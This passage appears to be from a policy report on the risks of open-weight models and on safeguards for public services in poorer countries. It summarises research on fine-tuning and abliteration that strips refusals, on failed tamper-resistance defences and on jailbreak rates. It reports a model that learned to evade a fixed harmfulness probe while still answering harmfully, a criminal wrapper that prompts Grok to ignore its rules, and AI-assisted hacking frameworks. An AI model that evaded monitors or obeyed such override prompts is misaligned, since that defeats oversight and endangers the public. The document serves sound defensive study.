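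Research on other languages has found similar results. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, report that models fine-tuned for languages with little available text tend to give unsafe answers more often than models fine-tuned for languages with plenty of it.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that even ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, substantially reduced the safety of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The same Llama model kept refusing in Cao and colleagues' test, but the two teams may have trained it for different lengths of time or with different settings. A developer who uses only task data is probably at lower risk, but still needs to test the fine-tuned model.

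### Keeping refusals and restoring them

Such a test can be fairly small. Suppose a model answers 2% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 12% afterwards. Putting about 100 harmful requests to both versions would have an 80% chance of revealing the change, according to the standard calculation used earlier for the Kenyan trial. Writing those requests in the local language and judging the answers would take a few days of work. A team with spare computing power could also train several copies of its model and keep the one that answers the fewest harmful requests.

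Stopping the training early prevents only some of the loss of refusals. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, the share of harmful requests the model answered typically rose by 22 percentage points over 200 training steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps.

Developers can also limit the damage during fine-tuning. The method in *RefusalGuard* preserved refusals much better than ordinary fine-tuning, but the model may learn its new task less well. In one experiment with harmful training data, a Qwen model scored 63.5% on maths with this method and 72.5% with ordinary fine-tuning.

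Other methods repair a model after it has learned the new language. This is useful because few languages have their own collections of safety examples.

- Merging mixes the new model with the old one, as Orange did. *BYOL* (2026), a project that adapts models to more languages, found that merging helped keep the original English safety behaviour but was unlikely to be enough on its own.
- Layer swapping replaces parts of the local-language model with parts of a model trained for safety in English. In Shin and Hwang's tests, this reduced harmful answers while the model did about as well as before on general tests.
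- Weight editing makes a single calculated change to the small group of weights that seem most responsible for safety. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, tried it in eight languages and report far fewer successful attacks in those with little text.

All three methods carry over ideas of harm that the model learned mostly in English, so they may miss local threats. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) calls better safety data in the target language the most direct remedy. It describes work on Hindi where the quality of translated examples mattered more than their number, which is encouraging for a small team that can produce only a few hundred good ones.

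*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) restores safe behaviour to a model that has lost its refusals. Its training penalises the model whenever a probe detects harmfulness in the model's internal numbers. When the probe stayed fixed, the model soon learned to avoid detection while still giving harmful answers. When the researchers kept updating the probe, harmful answers fell sharply and the model kept at least 95% of its general ability.

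But the repaired models rarely refused harmful requests and often treated them as innocent. When asked how to make a bomb, a repaired Llama model explained that a "bomb" is an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The same behavior could cause trouble for a nurse who asks about a poisoning and gets a confident answer to a different question. If the model clearly refused, she would at least know to look elsewhere.

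A developer can also leave the model as it is and put a filter in front of it. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that a probe fitted to the original model could serve as the filter even after fine-tuning, because the model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe would add almost no computation, so it might suit an offline assistant. But it was less accurate on kinds of requests not included in its training data, and it would need testing in Acholi before anyone relied on it in that language.

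### Training meant to survive tampering

These repairs help only people who want a safe model. To stop everyone else, the original developer would have to publish the weights with built-in safeguards that survive tampering. Kuo and colleagues tested two designs for such safeguards.

TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning over and over while the developer is training the model, and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses afterwards. SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Training changes the weights a little at a time, in whatever direction most reduces the model's errors on the examples. SEAM compares that direction for harmful examples, h, with the direction for harmless ones, b:

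similarity = (h · b) ÷ (length of h × length of b)

A value of 1 means the two directions are the same, and −1 means they are exactly opposite. SEAM pushes the value towards −1, so that each step towards harmful answers also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

Kuo and colleagues attacked models protected in these ways without fine-tuning them. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to three standard sets of harmful requests, before and after abliteration.

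| Set of requests | Defence | Before | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | none | 13% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 26% |
| AdvBench | none | 5% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 62% |
| HarmBench | none | 7% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 33% |

TAR held up best, but before the attack the TAR-protected model gave far more harmful answers on HarmBench than the unprotected one did. The percentages after abliteration are somewhat higher than a single attempt would produce, because an attack counted as successful if any of up to 96 variations worked. Kuo and colleagues then added simulated abliteration to the defences' training, which reduced the success of such attacks by 10% to 20%.

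Hossain and colleagues tested seven defences, including TAR, against fine-tuning, and most failed. This is arguably a fairer test than abliteration, because TAR and SEAM were designed to stop fine-tuning. Four of the seven defences left average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of an unprotected model's. Two others cut Llama models' scores on the knowledge test from 38–46% to 7–9%, which would make the models useless to a clinic, and the tampered models still gave harmful answers. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

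Defences against harmful fine-tuning look much stronger in their designers' own tests than in tests by other researchers. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that designers often claim their defences can resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best held for only several hundred steps.

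A carefully tuned defence called Booster cut Qwen 3 8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a much weaker attack, in which 2% of the training examples were harmful and training lasted at most 64 steps. It cut a Llama model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. A defence like this won't stop a determined attacker, but it could protect an honest developer who unknowingly scraped a few harmful examples from the web.

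### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Since refusals are hard to protect, a developer might try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion weights. They reported that the model resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on that subject, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

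Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged this result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026). They argue that how fast a model learns a subject depends partly on how its weights are arranged, and that different arrangements can give identical answers. For example, a toy model that multiplies two weights gives 4 with either 2 × 2 or 8 × 0.5. If training adds 0.1 to the second weight, the first product rises to 4.2 and the other to 4.8, an increase four times as large.

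Researchers rescaled some of the weights in O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models without changing either model's answers. They then trained each model for 293 steps on multiple-choice biology questions from a test of hazardous knowledge.

| Model | Correct on the training questions | Correct on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
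| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling let the filtered model catch up on the questions it trained on. It also made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one on new questions. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance.

That conclusion goes a bit further than the results support. A model can answer the training questions from memory, so the new questions are better evidence of what it has learned. On the new questions, the rescaled filtered model still scored six points below the ordinary unfiltered one. With only three runs per model, the gap could be due to chance or to a real benefit of filtering. The experiment does show that slow relearning is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

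Filtering has other limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that their model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. A developer has to filter before training begins, so filtering can't fix models that people have already downloaded. It also can't prevent romance scams, because a scammer needs only friendly, fluent messages, which any useful model can write.

Developers would like to be able to remove a dangerous ability from a finished model. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested methods for doing this on models with up to eight billion weights. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, including geography facts and the programming language Perl. A method had to remove the ability, survive fine-tuning and abliteration, and leave related skills intact. No method met all three requirements.

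In one experiment, researchers trained models to refuse 159 geography questions, and they refused every one. But when the models rated answers from a list that included the right one, they picked it 91% of the time. A model without this training picked it 96% of the time. The list came from a weaker model that was usually right, so this would be a poor way to extract secrets. Still, the result suggests that a model can refuse a question while keeping much of the knowledge needed to answer it.

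The model's skill in Perl, a programming language, was easier to remove but came back quickly. Changing a single layer reduced this skill in all five attempts without much damage to others. Training on just eight examples then restored at least half of what the model had lost. Changing many layers usually damaged the model's output or its skill in Bash, another programming language.

Compressing a model can also restore information that its developers removed. Proud and Fram cite earlier research in which this happened with 4-bit compression, which is common for models that run on phones. Developers who rely on removing information should therefore test the compressed file that users will download, as well as the original.

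### Models that refuse little from the start

Some open models answer many harmful requests even before anyone alters their weights. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, published tests of DeepSeek's models. According to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals, compared with 8% for American models.

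TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek's models and 5% to 12% for the American ones. The American systems in the evaluation included gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI has published, so publishing weights does not have to result in poor refusals. The US government had a political interest in the outcome. In the announcement from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, the US commerce secretary said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". Independent tests would therefore be useful, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

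Newer Chinese models do better in some areas. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But when no malicious purpose was stated, it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

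CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and tested the American models through APIs with the providers' filters switched on. This fairly compares what users can get, but it shows less about how well each developer trained its model to refuse. In the African-language study described earlier, the open Qwen 3.5 27B refused harmful requests in English as often as GPT-5.2 did when no jailbreaks were used.

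The British and American institutes also tested Kimi K3 together just before Moonshot published its weights, and reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated company-network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a much harder target.

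Z.ai tried to add more safeguards to GLM-5.3, which it released in August 2026. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen describe three layers of protection. Z.ai screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and trains the model to reject malicious tasks, but only the training comes with the downloaded weights.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, published the results, so the comparison deserves some caution. But the GLM-5.3 finding is consistent with the government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which also found that safeguards allowed help with building attacks.

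### Fine-tuning on the provider's computers

An API does not by itself make fine-tuning safe. In 2023, Qi and colleagues also weakened the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo without access to its weights, by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service.

The provider can inspect the training examples, mix safety examples into the customer's data, and test the resulting model. Hossain and colleagues note that defences applied during or after fine-tuning need this kind of central control. No one can make people who download a model apply these defences.

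Hossain and colleagues describe research in which customers could get past a provider's checks on training data by using data that looked harmless, or by mixing a small share of harmful examples with many good ones. But the fine-tuned model still runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can monitor it and withdraw it. If the provider later finds a better test for hidden harm, it can recheck every customer's model.

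These checks also help honest customers, since fine-tuning on a harmless dataset can weaken a closed model's refusals as well as an open one's. A provider that tests every fine-tuned model could warn a charity about weakened refusals before patients use the model. But if the provider tests only in English, it could approve a model that no longer refuses harmful requests in Hausa. The charity would still need its own Hausa speakers to try such requests, as it would with open weights.

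## How locally run models are misused

In 2024, the Russian propaganda network CopyCop was probably using OpenAI's models to write fake news articles. By 2025 it was running altered copies of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 on its own computers, according to Recorded Future, a security company that tracked it in both years. Meta could not cut off CopyCop's access to those copies, as OpenAI could have done by closing its accounts.

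CopyCop's move to open weights shows that some people use them to get away from a provider. The harm this added is harder to judge, because the network had already produced plenty of propaganda with a closed model.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to assess marginal risk, the measure that the US government used in its 2024 review of open weights. They compare deliberate misuse of open models with what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow:

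marginal risk = expected harm with the weights public − expected harm without them

A test in which an open model writes a phishing email measures only part of the first term. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of a full analysis, illustrated here with a romance scam:

1. Specify the threat. A gang in Cambodia might use the model to write loving messages to men in Indonesia.
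2. Estimate the existing risk. The gang may already do this with paid staff, templates or a closed model.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as banks' fraud checks and account bans by messaging companies.
4. Look for evidence of what the public weights add, such as more victims or larger losses.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

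Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that the evidence of marginal risk was weak for several kinds of misuse. Earlier studies had disagreed partly because each covered only some of the steps needed to assess that risk.

Developers who release models often can miss a large total increase in harm if they compare each release only with the one before. If each release raises the harm by 10%, every increase looks minor, but after ten releases the harm is 2.6 times what it was at the start.

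To ask whether an API would have prevented a harm, one also needs to know what the abuser would do after losing access:

share of misuse prevented = d × (1 − s)

A provider prevents d(1 − s) of the misuse, where d is the share it stops and s is the share of those abusers who switch to something just as good. If it stops 60% of scammers and 90% of those switch, it prevents only 6% of the misuse. If 30% switch, it prevents 42%. One good open model raises s for every API, so the first public release of a dangerous ability matters much more than the tenth.

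### Sexual images

Open models have added to the harm from sexual images. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted on one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under British law. The analysts learned from discussions on the forum that offenders favoured open image models, which they ran offline on their own computers, so no company could see the requests.

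The IWF found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. These counts include only the videos analysts found, so better searching may explain some of the rise, though it could hardly explain all of it.

Adults are victims too. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute reported in 2025 that the public could download nearly 35,000 image models altered to imitate particular people. These models had been downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of them imitated women. Many were evidently intended for making sexual images, and creating a model took as few as 20 photographs of the victim. The download figure is not a count of abusive images, because some downloads led to none and a single downloaded model can produce any number.

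A provider that filtered requests and results could have blocked most of this misuse, so d in the formula above would have been high. Offenders had no easy substitute before open image models existed, so s would have been low.

A closed model nevertheless produced one of the largest recorded waves of sexual images. Around the new year of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. After an outcry, Grok's developer, xAI, restricted the feature, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. xAI could have prevented the abuse from the start but chose weak safeguards. It could still turn the feature off, however, which nobody can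 do with the 35,000 downloadable files.

### Fraud

Most of the evidence about fraud involves closed models. In 2025, Reuters interviewed Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan whom traffickers had forced to work in a scam compound on the Myanmar-Thailand border. He said workers there routinely used ChatGPT to write convincing messages. OpenAI has banned scam networks in the same region, as described earlier.

Criminals also sell chatbots made for crime. The best known, WormGPT, appeared in 2023, and its seller reportedly built it on GPT-J, an early open model. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined two newer products sold under the same name. Its researchers used deceptive prompts to extract the chatbots' instructions. They found that one product was little more than the API for Grok, a closed model, with a prompt telling it to ignore its rules. The other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model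 from the French company Mistral.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) suggests that filters would do little to stop romance scams. Its researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations and estimated that 87% of the work was routine conversation that a model could do. In a small week-long experiment, 46% of volunteers chatting with a model agreed to its harmless request, compared with 18% of those chatting with a person. Popular safety filters flagged none of the scam conversations, because nearly every message was friendly small talk.

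An API provider would have to catch such scammers from an account's usage pattern, or from a tip like the one WhatsApp gave OpenAI. A banned gang could switch to an open model that runs on one ordinary computer, because writing affectionate messages doesn't require a very capable model. Open weights probably add little to this kind of fraud now, since closed models already help with it. Open weights would matter more if providers became much better at catching scammers.

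### Cyberattacks

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. As Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the agency attributed the attackers' speed, persistence and low costs to automated hacking programs combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It did not say how many attacks used open models and how many used resellers.

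These programs, which the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, began as tools for testing an organisation's own defences. A person names a target, a language model generates commands to attack it, and the program runs them and returns the results to the model, which then generates the next commands. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the tools inside the frameworks gave a typical attacker no new abilities. The frameworks worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little. So far, the marginal risk has come from many more attacks of a familiar kind.

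The NCSC named ARTEX as the main framework in use. Its developer published it in the summer of 2026 and took it down on October 8 after reports of abuse, but copies kept circulating, as happens with open weights. According to the FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), criminals used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions and stole the personal details of about 67,000 people. In some intrusions, the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in less than three hours.

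Investigators have some evidence of which models attackers use because many attackers left their ARTEX control panels open to the internet. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, a post by the security company Censys, counted 1,465 machines with exposed panels, though some may have belonged to legitimate testers. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the FBI found attacker-controlled panels mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models. These models were capable and fairly cheap, and the FBI saw no sign that they refused requests presented as security testing.

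DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, but the FBI alert does not show that anyone ran them locally, so these attacks may not count against open weights. According to the alert, ARTEX connects to outside model providers. Many of the attackers may therefore have been paying customers of an API, either DeepSeek's own or a hosting company's. If so, a provider that checked its customers' requests could have stopped many of the attacks, and apparently none did so effectively.

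Johnson also reports remarks at a security conference by Eric Loui of CrowdStrike, a security company that tracks dozens of groups that hand decisions to AI. Loui said the safeguards on older DeepSeek models "are easy to overcome". If a model refuses, the attacker can start a new session and try again. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked a model, which Loui did not name, to find a way in. Ninety minutes later it had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's website handled its database.

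In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software, known as LAMEHUG, with the name of an AI model written into its code. The software sent requests to that model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5 Coder, through the hosting service Hugging Face, and ran the commands that came back on the victim's computer. Hugging Face could have disabled the software by cancelling its access keys, but only after someone had discovered it.

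Attackers also want closed models. ARTEX can use Claude and GPT, and Amazon found groups using it to steal keys for AI services, then using the stolen keys to pay for the next round of theft. SecurityWeek describes a campaign that began on December 28, 2025 and made 80,469 attempts in 11 days to find badly configured servers that exposed access to commercial models. Anthropic's records, discussed earlier, include a group that used Claude against more than 20 organisations.

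Closed models are more valuable to attackers the further open ones lag behind. Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, came out in January 2026, one to two months after the American models that evaluators compared it with. Lawfare reports that it was competitive with them on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. It may still be good enough to exploit the known weaknesses that the NCSC describes. Attackers who need a flaw nobody has found before still benefit more from the best closed models, so a ban would hurt them more.

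### Altered models and unlocked servers

People who want a language model without refusals can download one that someone else has altered. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj counted 8,608 collections of files on Hugging Face that offered models with altered safety behaviour. Twenty representative altered models complied with an average of 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for unaltered ones. More than half of the collections used a file format meant for ordinary computers. Some users want such models for fiction, security work or research, so the count measures supply and is only weak evidence of crime.

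Some people use models on other people's computers without permission. Ollama is a popular free program for running open-weight models. By default, it accepts requests only from the machine it is installed on, but users who follow common setup guides open it to other devices, and it does not require a password. If the machine is also reachable from the internet, any stranger can use the model while the machine's owner pays for the electricity.

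Over most of a year, *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and Censys, and *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scanned the internet for machines running models locally.

| | SentinelLABS | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Days of scanning | 293 | 362 |
| Exposed machines or addresses found in total | 175,108 | 152,137 |
| Seen only once, or on only one day | 36% | 26% |
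| Long-lasting group | 13%, each seen more than 100 times | 10%, each seen on at least 90 days |

The totals overstate how many computers are available at any moment. Xu and colleagues found 16,059 on their last day of scanning, in February 2026, up 53% in a year. A home computer whose internet address changes can also be counted several times in their total.

Neither survey measured misuse. SentinelLABS found at least 201 machines, about 0.1% of the total, with standard instructions that removed the model's safety limits, but it could see only instructions that the machines disclosed. Nearly half of all the machines it surveyed advertised that their models could operate other software, which could let a stranger do more than generate text. For five known security flaws, owners upgraded the software at fewer than 3% of the affected addresses while Xu and colleagues were watching.

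A clinic that lets several tablets share one local model has to open the server to other devices, and a mistake in doing so could expose the server to the internet. Outsiders could then run the model, which would raise the clinic's electricity bill, and could gain access to patients' records. A password and a firewall would prevent this, but someone has to set them up. Running the model on a phone, or on a laptop that stays offline, avoids the problem.

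### Propaganda and faked politicians

CopyCop, which moved to Llama, is the best-documented case of a propaganda group running its own language model. Recorded Future counted more than 200 new fake news sites from the network in 2025. Most were aimed at the United States, France and other rich countries, but the network also began publishing in Swahili. Many of the articles seem to have had few real readers, so the move to Llama may have protected the network's supply of text more than it increased its influence.

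People have also used closed services to make propaganda in poorer countries. In January 2023, videos circulated in Burkina Faso, a low-income country, in which computer-generated Americans urged people to support the military government. Whoever made the videos used a paid service from the London company Synthesia, which later banned the accounts responsible. Before Bangladesh's election in January 2024, the *Financial Times* found pro-government news clips made with HeyGen, another hosted service. On election day, fake videos showed two candidates announcing that they had withdrawn.

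Fact-checkers can often show that such a video is fake, but they can rarely tell which program made it. It is therefore unclear whether a provider had a chance to intervene with the videos of the Bangladeshi candidates. Synthesia's ban came after people had watched the Burkina Faso videos, and a false claim on polling day that a candidate has withdrawn can affect the vote even if people believe it for only a few hours. A provider can help more by blocking the faces of known politicians in advance, but to do this in Bangladesh it has to know who is running.

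Open weights also make synthetic content harder to label. A provider can add a hidden mark to everything its service produces. But people who run a model themselves can leave such marks out, or remove ones the developer built into the weights, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai.

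### Biology

No public record links a biological attack to help from a language model, so the evidence comes from experiments. In the largest, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code.

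Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Because the study compared the models with the internet, it is a good test of how much risk they add over older tools, and the result is reassuring about novices in 2025. So few people in either group finished that the study can't rule out a substantial effect, and it doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with the same help. The models were from mid-2025, and the best open-weight models have probably overtaken them since.

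The trial did not compare open models with closed ones. OpenAI came closer to doing so in August 2025, when it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable in biology as possible before publishing it. The altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 and only slightly better than other open models in some areas. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but it did estimate what publishing the model would add to what was already available.

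An API could offer real protection against the misuse of models to make biological weapons, because dangerous biology questions are much easier to recognise than a scammer's small talk, and few people have an innocent need for the most detailed answers. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. An API's protection will last only until an open model can give equally useful help. A single successful attack could kill people in every country, so even a small chance of one deserves more weight than the lack of cases suggests.

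### Where the harm falls

People in poorer countries are among the victims of AI misuse, though the records rarely show whether an open model was involved. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminals were holding about 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia, both lower-middle-income countries, and forcing them to run online scams. Traffickers had recruited some of them from African countries.

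Weak defences make the same attack more damaging. In Interpol's 2025 assessment of cybercrime in Africa, only 30% of the countries surveyed had a system for reporting incidents and 19% had a database of threats. Nine in ten said that their police or prosecutors needed significant improvement. A hospital in such a country may be running software with known flaws, which automated attackers look for. The cheap attacks that the NCSC describes are worrying for places that criminals once ignored because there was little to steal, since a poor district hospital becomes worth attacking if another thousand targets cost almost nothing to try.

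No public evidence links any of this misuse to a model deployed for patients, pupils or farmers in a low-income setting. The offline assistants described earlier run on a small number of phones and laptops, and a criminal would gain nothing by stealing a device for a model that anyone can download.

When Google publishes Gemma, both clinics and criminals can download it. A Ugandan clinic that later installs Gemma adds almost nothing to what criminals can do. A health ministry should therefore choose between an API and open weights mainly by what each does for its own patients, because the risk to everyone else depends on the developer's decision to publish, which the ministry hardly influences.

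Local-language models may be an exception. A scammer who writes bad Acholi is easy to spot, and a model that writes it well would remove that warning sign. Nobody seems to have recorded such a case. Closed models will eventually write Acholi well too, but their providers could at least look for scammers among their users.

### Cases that nobody records

Anthropic and OpenAI publish many more cases of misuse than anyone publishes about local models. That is weak evidence that closed models cause more harm, because a crime enters the public record only if several things happen:

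recorded cases = actual cases × share noticed × share where someone identifies the model × share published

Suppose closed and local models each contribute to 1,000 frauds, and somebody notices 10% of each. A closed model's provider always knows which model the fraudster used. For a local model, an investigator can work this out in perhaps one case in twenty. If a fifth of the cases in which the model is identified become public, the public record will contain 20 frauds with closed models and one with a local model, even though the true numbers are equal.

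Anthropic's reports cover only misuse of the company's own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the most capable attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched.

The known cases of open-model misuse mostly came to light because people were careless. Offenders discussed their tools on a forum, attackers left control panels open, and programmers left a model's name in their software. More careful people will be missing from the record and may prefer different models. Bengio and colleagues say that scams and non-consensual sexual images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are is still limited. The record is probably most biased in poor countries, where a victim may have nowhere to report a crime and no police unit able to examine a computer.

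The lack of known cases doesn't prove hidden harm either. Researchers could reduce the uncertainty without providers' logs by interviewing convicted fraudsters and people who have escaped from scam compounds about the tools they used, and by examining computers that police seize. Okindo's account came from one such interview.

### Open models for defence

Defenders also have reasons to want a model that no provider can monitor or switch off. After hackers broke into Hugging Face, the company needed to sort through a huge volume of attack records. According to LRQA, a company that tests organisations' security, Hugging Face said it could not use public hosted models and ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. No internal data left its network, and the model almost never refused questions about hacking, so the lack of safeguards that helps attackers also helped Hugging Face respond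 to the attack. LRQA adds that Hugging Face earns its money from AI and has an interest in promoting it.

A national cybersecurity team investigating a stolen health database could need a locally run model, because sending the evidence to a foreign company might expose patients again. But GLM-5.2 requires expensive hardware, so a small team in a poor country would probably have to rent a server or use a weaker model. Open weights also let outside researchers inspect a model for flaws and build their own defences, such as the small safety filter that Azime and colleagues trained for ten African languages.

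These uses don't cancel out the attackers' gains. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker can try again when a model makes a mistake, but a defender's model could hurt patients if it wrongly shuts down a hospital's records.

For most public services, the cheapest protection is ordinary good security practice, which has little to do with AI. The NCSC says that such practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and today's attack frameworks produce so much conspicuous network activity that they are easy to detect. A ministry that installs updates, removes forgotten servers and pays somebody to read the alerts will be safer from attacks that use either open or closed models. Many low-income countries have too few people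 who can do that work.

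## Arrangements between an API and full release

Toh and Jain argue that developers should not publish the weights of the most capable AI models, because nobody can regain control of a published file. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights pushes people towards tools that nobody supervises and makes poor countries more dependent on foreign companies. Several arrangements between an API and full release, some existing and others only proposed, could partly address both concerns.

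### The case for holding back the strongest models

Toh and Jain sort AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could download systems for learning, which would have limited abilities. Systems for research and business would come with stricter checks on users as their abilities rose. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, through a service that keeps records. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would judge each system on four points and apply the strictest result:

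tier = highest of (capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record)

Under one tiered scheme, a modest model that can acquire resources and start other AI programs by itself could fall under strict rules. A clinic's assistant has no obvious place in the scheme, because the lowest tier is for education and the fields that raise a system's tier include aviation and finance but not medicine. A regulator could leave a midwife's offline assistant open because the model is small, or restrict it because its mistakes could be fatal.

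The argument is right that developers can't recall published weights. It also depends on the withheld model being more dangerous than the models people can already download, and staying ahead of them long enough to matter. The lead is currently short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. By early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 93 days and Amazon Ergo by 177. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate from the UK AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind in hacking ability.

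A company that holds back a model may therefore delay criminals by only three to seven months, unless other developers hold theirs back too. An American restriction would also miss many of the strongest open models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four releases for February to August 2026, and all are Chinese. Toh and Jain accept that weights leak and that some developers will publish anyway, but they expect their tiers to make such releases rarer. Even a few months' delay could be valuable if software makers use the time to fix flaws.

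### The case against restriction

Gomes's argument holds only if people who lose access move to less supervised tools and poor countries have no better way of getting capable AI. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025, before US authorities broke it up. This shows that rich buyers will evade hardware controls, but it is weak evidence of what a clinic would do. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. This supports the claim that bans shift use elsewhere, but many public tools are hosted services such as ChatGPT, whose providers can still watch for misuse.

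The claim about dependence is stronger, because most countries have few of the processors that large models need. Gomes points out that these countries can download smaller models and run them on ordinary servers. Toh and Jain would leave many of those models open, so they and Gomes disagree mainly about models like Kimi K3, which need a data centre. Gomes also accepts that limiting access can reduce risk when a model has extreme capabilities.

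Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to compare the two arguments. Withholding a model delays only the people who can't get a substitute. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year, the ability that immediate release adds for that group, measured t years later, is:

added ability = usefulness × e^(−λt)

In Commey's example, sophisticated attackers find substitutes for the model at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at a rate of 0.70. After a year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute even without release. Release would therefore give the attackers 39% of the model's full usefulness and the defenders 50%. Casual criminals, who have almost no way to find a substitute, would gain nearly all of the model's usefulness.

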